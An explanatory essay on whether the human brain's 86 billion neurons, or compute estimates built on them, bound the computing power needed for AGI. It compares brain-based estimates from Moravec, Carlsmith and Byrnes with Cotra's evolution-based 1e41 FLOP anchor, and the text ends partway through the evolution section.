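# Does the number of neurons in the human brain bound the compute needed for artificial general intelligence?

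## What is being counted: neurons, operations, and the compute to run or to train a system

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that receive, process and pass on its signals. It is the only working example of the full range of human cognitive abilities, so forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, have long used it to estimate how much hardware AGI needs. Hans Moravec in 1998 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005 forecast when computers would match the brain's raw capacity. The question is whether the neuron count, or a figure calculated from it, bounds the computing power, or "compute", that AGI needs.

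On one view, the number of neurons in the human brain does bound the compute needed for artificial general intelligence, at least roughly. The brain performs a certain number of operations per second, so a computer with that capacity would be enough, given the right software. The opposing view is that AI developers must search for that software, as evolution searched for the brain's design over hundreds of millions of years, so the relevant figure is the total computation of evolution. That total exceeds the computation of a single human lifetime by a factor of about 10^17.

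A gap of that size matters a great deal for judging how near AGI is. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute transformative AI would need and how fast the available compute was growing, and used these to work out when there would be enough. Transformative AI here means AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, compares her growth figures with later data. She had expected the available compute, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but according to the later data it grew about 10.7-fold a year. Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by almost two years at her rate and by about one year at the faster rate. Seventeen orders of magnitude would take about 31 years at her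 rate and between 16 and 17 years at the faster one, if such growth could last that long. That is doubtful, because spending on chips cannot outgrow the economy forever.

### Neurons, synapses and firing rates

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals from other cells, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon to its endings. Each ending meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a very thin gap. The spike can release chemicals into the gap, which raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage, making it more or less likely to fire.

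Synapses differ in how strongly they act on the receiving cell. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, explains that neuroscientists often summarise the expected effect of one spike in a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of the two cells. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. Estimates of the brain's computation need this rate as well as the number of neurons or synapses, because how much happens in the brain each second depends on how often its cells fire.

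For a long time, textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion, but the source of that figure is unknown. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes an informal 2007 survey of senior neuroscientists. Most believed that science had settled the number, but none could cite an original reference for it. Azevedo and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, published the first direct count of a whole human brain only in 2009.

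Neurons are hard to count because they are packed far more densely in some parts of the brain than in others, so a few small tissue samples are a poor guide to the whole. The group avoided this problem by dissolving the tissue. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a study of carnivore brains, describes the same technique. The researchers dissolve a region of the brain in detergent until only a suspension of cell nuclei remains, then shake it until it is uniform. They count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope and scale up to the whole suspension. To estimate the number of neurons, they multiply that total by the fraction of nuclei that contain NeuN, a protein that marks nearly all types of neuron.

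The result was 86 billion neurons and about 85 billion other cells. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that people usually associate with human intelligence, makes up 82 percent of the brain's mass but holds only about 16 billion neurons, or 19 percent of the total. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about 69 billion neurons in a tenth of the mass.

Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the well-known figure of 86 billion neurons rests on four brains, all male, and calculates that four data points show only that the average lies between about 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he could find, on five elderly women, gave an average of 67 billion. The two sets of results do not overlap, and the difference has no clear explanation. Roberto Lent, whose group produced the lower count, defends the original figure in *Yes, the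 human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He answers the complaint about sample size by stressing how difficult research on post-mortem human brains is, though he too recommends caution in using such estimates. Goriely seems right about the statistics. However, the dispute hardly matters for estimating compute, because the whole disputed range, from 61 to 99 billion, spans a factor of 1.6, while other quantities in the argument are uncertain by factors of ten, a hundred or more.

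A decent reason to count neurons is that their number tracks ability across species better than brain size does. Herculano-Houzel gives the example of the capuchin monkey, whose 52-gram brain supports a far richer repertoire of behaviour than the 75-gram brain of the capybara, a giant rodent. The monkey has 3.7 billion neurons and the capybara 1.6 billion. But a correlation among animals whose neurons are broadly alike cannot be used to convert neurons into equivalent parts of a computer program.

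A parameter in an artificial neural network corresponds more closely to a synapse than to a neuron. The network consists of simple units with connections between them, and each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. These weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A unit corresponds loosely to a neuron, and a weight to the strength of a synapse. Google's 2022 language model PaLM has about 540 billion parameters, roughly six times the brain's 86 billion neurons, but this does not make it six times the size of a brain, because the ratio compares weights with neurons.

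The brain has many more synapses than neurons, and nobody has counted them directly across a whole human brain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* bases its estimate on the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex and has about 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4e14 synapses (1e14 is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros). AI Impacts found no convincing measurements of synapse density for the rest of the brain, so it divided the neocortex's total by the neocortex's share of the brain's volume, about 80 percent, and alternatively by its share of the brain's energy use, about 44 percent. This gave a range of 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses for the whole brain. Other sources quote anything from 1e14 to 1e15, sometimes without a citation. One popular figure, 7e14, apparently comes from applying the neocortex's 7,000 synapses per neuron to every neuron in the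 brain.

The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, roughly 200 to 2,000 times the number of parameters in PaLM. This is a better comparison than one with neurons, though still a rough one, since a biological synapse changes on several timescales at once and a model's weight normally stays fixed after training. A neuron count treats all neurons as equal, even though they differ widely in how many synapses they have. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses each, whereas a Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have up to 200,000.

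### Operations, and the difference between running and training

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The total number of FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. A slow computer can complete any total if it has enough time, but to hold a conversation at human speed it must perform enough operations per second.

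An estimate of the brain's compute in FLOP/s describes how fast a computer would have to be to perform the brain's tasks. It does not imply that neurons do decimal arithmetic. The computer would also need enough memory and the ability to move data around quickly. Carlsmith sets these requirements aside to isolate the operations, and warns that his estimates therefore don't show which actual machines could perform those tasks.

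Running compute is the rate, in FLOP/s, that a finished system needs to run. Training compute is the total, in FLOP, used to train it. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with ResNet-152, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. It needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image, and training it took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times as much. On a processor that performs 1e14 FLOP/s, assuming generously that it is never idle, classifying one image takes a tenth of a millisecond and training takes a little over a day.

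Training takes more compute than running a system because it consists largely of running the system over and over. The network starts with useless weights. It classifies some images, the training procedure calculates how to change each weight to reduce the errors, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can skip the training and use only the small amount of compute needed to run the system.

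The compute needed to run a brain-sized system is therefore different from the compute needed to train it. The neuron count bears most directly on the compute to run the system. It has some bearing on training, since a system that needs more compute for each run also needs more for millions of runs, but estimating the training total requires the number of runs, which the neuron count does not give.

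### What a bound would be

A bound on the compute for a task can be an upper bound, which is an amount that is enough, or a lower bound, which is an amount below which the task cannot be done. Someone who says that AGI "needs" as much compute as a brain may mean either, and the evidence for the two is very different.

A working brain is evidence for an upper bound on the minimum compute needed for its abilities. If a computer could reproduce everything in the brain that matters for those abilities at some number of FLOP/s, then that number is enough for at least one design, the brain's own. Carlsmith's estimates all have this form. He is explicit that none of his methods directly measures the minimum, because the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at long multiplication than any human and uses a tiny fraction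 of the brain's hardware. Most of what people do with their brains may have no such shortcut, but that would be hard to prove, because the proof would have to rule out every design that uses less compute, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Even as an upper bound, the brain offers limited practical help, because engineers can know that a design exists without knowing what it is. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Computing power is hardly the obstacle with so few cells, yet by the time of Carlsmith's report in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A map of the connections leaves out too much of what the cells do. The fruit fly now has a complete map as well, with 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections according to Scientific American,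 but an equally detailed map of the human brain would have to cover more than a million times as many connections.

More measurement may not fully solve the problem either. Carlsmith cites a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and manipulate every part of it, the methods revealed interesting structure in the data without meaningfully explaining how the chip processes information. So someone with a powerful enough computer and excellent recordings of a brain might still lack the program to run.

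The compute the brain uses to run does not cap the compute needed to find the program in the first place. Evidence about the compute for that search has to come from searches that succeeded. Evolution is one, and in principle it also supports an upper bound, because a search of that size produced the human brain and so can be enough. Whether it would be enough a second time depends on how lucky the first search was. Engineers may not need to search as long, just as a system smaller than the brain may still succeed. A child also learns successfully, with vastly less compute, but starts with a brain that evolution had already shaped. The compute used in a lifetime is therefore only part of the total, unless that starting point contributes very little.

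The table gives the disputed figures. The figure for running the brain is Carlsmith's. The evolutionary total is Cotra's median estimate, taken from a summary of her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI. The first row is a rate, so comparing it with the totals below requires multiplying it by a length of time.

| Quantity | Kind of figure | Rough magnitude |
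|---|---|---|
| Running one human brain | Rate | 1e15 FLOP/s (plausible range 1e13 to 1e17) |
| One brain from birth to adulthood | Total | 1e24 FLOP |
| All nervous systems over evolutionary history | Total | 1e41 FLOP |

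## The view that a brain-sized computer is enough

Using the brain as a benchmark for AGI requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and the roboticist Hans Moravec was among the first to make one.

### Moravec's scaling from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because engineers could already do its job with computers. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying signals about edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 1e9, instructions per second. The brain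 has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which brings the total to 1e14 instructions per second. An instruction is not quite a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

His earlier estimates were lower. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching events in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 1e12 operations per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he started from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 1e13. By 1998 he was scaling by brain volume instead of neuron count, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

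In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), critics questioned Moravec's scaling from the retina to the whole brain. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of brain emulation, noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neuron count would give 1e12 to 1e13 instructions per second, less than Moravec's figure, although Sandberg wrote that this estimate might be too low. He also doubted that the retina was a fair sample, because it is highly optimised and has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may pack in far more computing. Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same material and energy, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He conceded that the retina is untypical and that his estimate could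 be too high or too low.

Moravec also checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3e12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But there is no independent evidence for that fraction, so the match is a weak test of his estimate.

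Moravec revised his dates as he revised his estimates. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the necessary hardware in about ten years. By 1988 he expected a $10,000 computer to be powerful enough by about 2020 or 2030, and in 1998 he predicted that cheap machines would have suitable hardware in the 2020s. The 1998 forecast was fairly accurate. In 2020 Carlsmith listed a processor that performed about 1e14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, and by 2023 a graphics card for gaming computers was nearly as fast.

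But when those cards went on sale, nobody had a program that made one of them the equal of a person. The economist Robin Hanson had raised this possibility in 1998. Moravec's evidence that AI improves as fast as researchers get better hardware came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they seemed limited by processing power. They had instead chosen problems that seemed limited by how much knowledge a program had, where better hardware would not necessarily bring progress. Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and takes enormous computing power as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. His answer seems to concede much of Hanson's point, since a computer with enough power would still need to acquire that knowledge.

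### Four ways to estimate the brain's compute

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, written after conversations with more than 30 experts, is the most thorough attempt to improve on such figures. Carlsmith groups the available estimates under four methods. Moravec's uses the "functional method", which takes the compute machines need to approximate the function of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. Eric Drexler made a similar estimate in 2019 using neural networks that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text, and concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the whole brain.

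Carlsmith gives this method less weight than the mechanistic one described below. Nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does, so it is hard to say when a machine has matched it, and the retina may not be representative of the rest of the brain. Moravec's figures allow 1,000 instructions per second for each fibre of the optic nerve, but newer deep neural networks that predict the firing of single neurons, including retinal ones, use between 1e7 and 1e10 FLOP/s per cell. These networks fit the recordings well, but their developers were not trying to minimise compute, and Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence that more compute is needed.

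The "limit method" is based on Landauer's principle, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020). Under this physical principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature this minimum is about 3e-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. (Sandberg got about 2e22 in 2016 because he used a smaller minimum energy.) If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for every bit the brain erases, it needs at most about 7e21 FLOP/s.

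Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this ceiling, though he does not consider the argument conclusive. The ceiling is probably very loose. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, points out that an axon uses energy in proportion to its length just to move a spike, which erases no information. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates 1e10 to 1e11 times kT, and he finds it hard to believe that each spike involves millions of unavoidable operations.

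For the "communication method", AI Impacts estimated that the brain's neurons send each other between 1.8e13 and 6.4e14 signals per second. It then assumed that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a small number of existing computers, which gave about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports this figure without having vetted it. The brain's ratio may well be different, because a brain stores and processes information in the same place, whereas most computers move data between memory and processor.

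### The mechanistic method, step by step

Carlsmith relies most on his "mechanistic method", which estimates the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. It is hard to decide how much detail is enough. Each cell contains vast numbers of interacting molecules, and simulating them all would take an impractical amount of compute. Carlsmith therefore considers only the signals between cells. Whatever happens inside a neuron can affect a person's abilities only by changing the signals the neuron sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest.

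Most of the signalling takes place at synapses, which leads to a simple product:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Its energy use makes it very unlikely that each one receives about 100 spikes per second, the figure many older estimates assumed. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and put the actual average in the cortex at 0.16. Recordings from live animals tend to show higher rates, perhaps because electrodes miss the quiet cells. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses across the brain each second.

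The number of FLOP per spike is the least certain factor. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount equal to the synaptic weight. That is one addition, hence one FLOP, and it does not need much precision, since studies suggest that synapses store only a few bits each. Real synapses are messier. They release their chemicals with some randomness, and their effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over several milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for that time course alone. Carlsmith takes 100 FLOP per spike as his high figure, to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave a margin for whatever else the simple model omits. The two ends of his range are then:

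- low: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s
- high: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

This product leaves out the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. Although the brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, this computation can matter because a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second even when no spikes arrive. The common "integrate-and-fire" model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, takes roughly 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 1e17 for the brain, which is still only about the top of Carlsmith's range. Updating every synapse a thousand times a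 second, as some simulations do, would take 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update.

Carlsmith also has to assume that learning fits within this range, and that other signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue or signals from non-neuronal cells, adds little to the total. He finds these assumptions plausible but doesn't claim to have proved them. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed below 10 percent.

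Carlsmith's range matches earlier published estimates fairly well, but nearly all of them multiply synapses by firing rates in the same way, so a flaw in that method would affect them all. Carlsmith also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him lean towards lower figures. He offers his estimate only as an upper bound. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised him, expected that for some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain. If so, the estimate would also be close to a lower bound for those tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

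### Whether a gaming computer could do it

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, thinks Carlsmith was too cautious and considers 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. He starts with the same product but uses 1e14 synapses rather than 1e15, partly because the higher count seems to come from assuming that every neuron has the thousands of synapses that large cortical cells have. He takes a firing rate closer to 0.1 than to 1 spike per second, and thinks one FLOP per spike is plenty. These numbers already give at most 1e14 FLOP/s.

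Byrnes then argues that the real requirement could be about 100 times lower still, because engineers who understood the brain's learning methods would not simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. In a December 2025 update, he adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. A perfectly accurate emulator strained a 3-gigahertz computer, but less accurate ones ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

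Byrnes admits that he does not justify the figure of 100. The console example supports the general idea. But the programmers knew what the games were supposed to look like and could see which details did not matter, while nobody has that knowledge of the brain.

He defines AGI as a system that could do innovative science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allows researchers several years to make it efficient. He gives a 75 percent chance that, on those terms, a high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run one at human speed. Its Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were far less optimistic at the time, with a median of 3e17 FLOP/s for a less demanding kind of human-level AI five years after its first appearance.

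Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes of useful information, the amount someone would accumulate by retaining 100 bits every second for 25 years. The graphics card can read 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could read all of that information 100 times a second.

In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew part of this. He raised his estimate to at most about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He also conceded that he had confused the information a brain holds with the capacity it needs in order to learn. A learner may have to keep track of many hypotheses that turn out to be false, and so need far more room than its final knowledge takes up. Byrnes says that neither correction changes his headline odds much. But 100 gigabytes is about four times what the card's memory can hold, so the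 computer would have to compress the information or fetch some of it from slower storage, and the argument about reading speed no longer works as stated.

Some commenters on the post think he underestimated the hardware by more than that. One points out that a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers. Connections in the brain are sparse, so the card would waste most of its work on zeros, and imitating the brain this way might take 1e17 FLOP/s. A single brain-sized model would also have to read about 1e14 bytes per second from memory, a hundred times what the card can manage. A computer engineer who works on AI chips estimates one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses. Storing those 68 terabytes would take about 960 of the data-centre processors then in use, and the processors alone would cost roughly $24 million.

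Both objections assume that the computer must represent each synapse separately, which Byrnes rejects. He notes that existing AI systems recognise speech and images with far less than 68 terabytes. But his estimate that one gaming card is enough depends on a very compact design that nobody has built. The more pessimistic figures are a weaker objection to the wider view that a brain-sized computer is within reach, since a large AI company can easily afford $24 million of processors.

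Byrnes thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that AI researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute force. The first AGI, and even improved versions a few years later, would then need many orders of magnitude more compute than a brain. The brain would still show that a design needing less compute exists.

### How much a single neuron does

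These low estimates are all based on only a few operations per spike, which some neuroscientists think leaves out most of what a neuron does. A unit in an artificial neural network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. But a pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell in the cortex, has branching dendrites that can produce their own electrical spikes, so the effect of an input depends on where it arrives and what other inputs are arriving nearby.

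*Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of this research, describes a 2003 study in which Poirazi and Mel found that predicting the output of one pyramidal neuron takes an artificial network with at least two layers. The first-layer units correspond to the dendrites. More recent experiments show that some dendrites can compute a function that a single standard unit cannot, "exclusive or", by responding when either of two inputs is active but not when both are.

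Human neurons may be particularly capable in this respect. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports simulations in which a human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex could support about 25 independent dendritic spikes at once, compared with 14 in the equivalent rat neuron.

Beniaguev, Segev and London published the best-known result of this kind in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron and trained artificial networks to reproduce its response millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match it well. Carlsmith discusses a seven-layer version from 2020, which accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell body's voltage. He gives 1e7 to 1e10 FLOP/s per cell for such models, so 100 billion neurons would require 1e18 to 1e21 FLOP/s.

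The experiment does not really support multiplying Carlsmith's central estimate by a thousand to a million, as a brain made of such neurons would seem to require. The network reproduced another computer model, whose own accuracy is uncertain, and it did so in much finer detail than the brain may use. If the average firing rate carries most of the information, getting every millisecond right is unnecessary. A 2018 study by Ujfalussy and colleagues, also on a model neuron but with more lifelike inputs, reached over 90 percent accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single nonlinear function to the result. In addition, most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are much simpler than pyramidal cells.

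Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated about 1e21 FLOP/s in 2015 by counting computations that dendrites and other parts of the neuron might perform. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating every molecule in the brain, including random behaviour, would take 1e43 FLOP/s. At a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected a sufficiently detailed emulation to need between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s.

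Evidence that neurons are complex raises the amount of compute we can confidently call enough for AGI. It does not show that AGI needs that much, because evolution had to build with living cells, and much of their complexity may exist only to get reliable results from slow, noisy parts. But the evidence is a good reason to treat 1e14 or 1e15 FLOP/s as a best guess rather than a safe upper bound.

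### Neuron counts across species

Comparisons between animals also support using the brain to estimate the compute that general intelligence needs. If ability rises with the number of neurons across very different brains, perhaps computing capacity is most of what intelligence requires. The capuchin monkey and the capybara fit this pattern, and birds fit it even better. Crows and parrots solve problems about as well as many monkeys, with brains the size of a walnut or smaller. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. Large parrots and members of the crow family have as many neurons in the forebrain as some monkeys with much bigger brains.

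The number of neurons in the whole brain predicts ability less well than the number in the cortex, or its counterpart in birds. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found about 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and the elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human's. But if researchers choose which region to count after seeing which animals are clever, the better prediction is partly a result of that choice.

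Even a perfect correlation among animals could not show what another kind of machine would do with the same capacity, or how hard it was to find a design that uses extra neurons well. For example, Christiano remarked in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. Byrnes, who quotes the remark, checked the comparison and found it plausible, since a network that plays at superhuman level has perhaps 50 million parameters and a honey bee has around a billion synapses. Christiano also thought it conceivable that an intelligence no more sophisticated than a crow's could outdo people at science if it were designed specifically for that.

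### From running a brain to raising one

To get from running compute to training compute, supporters of the brain-based view multiply by the time a brain spends learning. Carlsmith's central estimate is 1e15 FLOP/s, and a person takes somewhat less than a billion seconds to grow up (20 years is about 6e8 seconds). Rounding up gives the lifetime anchor:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

A thousand processors, each running at 1e14 FLOP/s without idling, could do that much computation in about four months. Moravec already expected in 1998 that large computers at the factory would do the learning and each robot would receive a finished copy.

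The total rises and falls with the estimate of running compute:

| Estimate of running compute | FLOP/s | FLOP over 1e9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper bound | 1e14 | 1e23 |
| Carlsmith, central estimate | 1e15 | 1e24 |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1e22 to 1e26 |
| Dettmers | 1e21 | 1e30 |

Even with Dettmers's figure, the lifetime total is eleven orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate for evolution, so we can't decide which total is the right measure by working out how much computation a neuron does.

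A commenter on Byrnes's post does the same calculation for the parts of the cortex that handle language and gets 1e21 to 1e22 FLOP, less than the 3e23 used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Memory may be a tighter constraint than arithmetic. According to Byrnes, Jacob Cannell, who has written several essays on brain-based forecasts, expects training an AGI to take about 1,000 graphics cards, mainly because a single card cannot store enough.

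The lifetime anchor implies that training takes little compute compared with running. A brain uses about 20 times as much compute developing from a newborn's into a 20-year-old engineer's as it does in one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, put the same ratio for AI systems at several hundred million. Byrnes has no great explanation for this gap of seven orders of magnitude and mostly attributes it to different algorithms. Another explanation, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that a learner as large as the brain would ideally train for millions of years, but our ancestors died too soon for such long training to evolve. Byrnes is sceptical, partly because people's skills tend to level off within a normal lifetime. If Shulman is right, AI developers could gain a lot by training systems for much longer than a childhood, though they wouldn't need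 to do so just to match a person.

The estimate that AGI developers need 1e24 FLOP of compute assumes that a newborn's brain has little built in that took a lot of computation to find. But it already has a particular layout, particular rules for changing its synapses, and drives that direct its attention to faces and voices. Finding these could have taken a lot of computation even if they contain little information, just as a short password can take a very long time to guess.

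Byrnes accepts the premise. He thinks the brain's learning depends on some fine-tuned design, but no more than a small team of programmers could work out by trial and error. Moravec was less sure that a small team would be enough, but he thought the trial and error was feasible. In his reply to Hanson, he argued that evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 1e18 "survival experiments", including failures, and that engineers had already made much of the same progress.

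## The view that evolution's total computation is the right measure

Moravec's count of 1e18 survival experiments leaves out how much computing each one takes. Engineers who copied evolution's method would have to run two brain designs, perhaps each for a whole simulated lifetime, to find out which works better. If AI developers must search for a design in anything like this way, they need enough compute for all the trials, including the failures.

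The argument for measuring AGI by that total has four steps:

1. People's abilities depend on the design of the brain, which includes its layout, its rules for changing synapses and its drives. Evolution found this design by trial and error.
2. AI developers do not have the design. They must either copy it from the brain or search for one that works as well.
3. By 2020 nobody had managed to copy even the nervous system of a roundworm, so developers will probably have to search.
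4. Evolution's search is the one search known to have produced the human brain, so its cost is the best evidence of how much computing such a search takes.

If this view is right, the number of neurons in the brain has little bearing on how hard AGI is to build, because a brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s could have come from a short search or a very long one.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gives a reason to take the first step seriously. Bees, mice, octopuses, crows and dogs can learn skills that their ancestors never needed, so she thinks natural selection probably improved the ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations. AI developers train neural networks with a much cruder method, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights by the same rule for every example. Cotra doubts that researchers will design by hand a method that learns from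 as little data as a person does. They would have to search for one, and evolution may have already done that search for humans.

People have more often used evolution to argue that AGI is near. In 1976 Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two such arguments. One is that a blind process produced human intelligence, so the problem cannot be extremely hard, and clever engineers will soon solve it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this assumes engineers are good at such problems, and evolution is no evidence of that. They add that anyone confident enough in engineers does not need the argument.

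The other argument is that engineers could rerun evolution's search with genetic algorithms, which are programs that copy the most successful candidates with random changes over many generations. This argument assumes much less about engineers' skill, but it requires computers fast enough to match evolution. Shulman and Bostrom, and later Cotra, therefore tried to estimate how much computation evolution did.

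### Why the total is at most an upper bound

If engineers could repeat evolution's search and count on the same result, its total computation would be an upper bound on the compute needed for AGI. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) reviews criticisms of such estimates and calls the total a "soft upper bound". The bound is soft because it holds only if the estimate includes everything the search needed, engineers' methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, and a second search would be about as lucky as the first. It is hard to judge how lucky the first search was, because only the descendants of a successful search could be here to study it.

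Evolution's total computation cannot be treated as a lower bound on the compute needed for AGI, because nobody has shown that every shorter search would fail. Shulman and Bostrom say that genetic algorithms need not be the only way to produce intelligence, or the easiest. So the size of evolution's total does not by itself imply that AGI is far off.

Even supporters of these estimates mostly use them as limits. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends Cotra's method as a way to set limits, while agreeing with most of the specific weaknesses critics have pointed out. Cotra gives only about a 10 percent chance that the compute needed for transformative AI is close to evolution's total.

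If evolution wasted most of its computation, the upper bound is looser than it could be but still valid. A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out something the search needed, because the true total would then be higher and the published figure might not be an upper bound.

### Cotra's estimate

Cotra multiplies the time since the first nervous systems appeared by the computation that all animals' nervous systems together do per second. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other life with complex cells, about 600 million years ago. That is about 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounds down to 1e16.

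For the second factor she uses nematodes, a group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. Somewhere between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive at any moment, and she takes 1e21. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, or a little over one operation per synapse per second. The total is then:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s per worm = 1e41 FLOP

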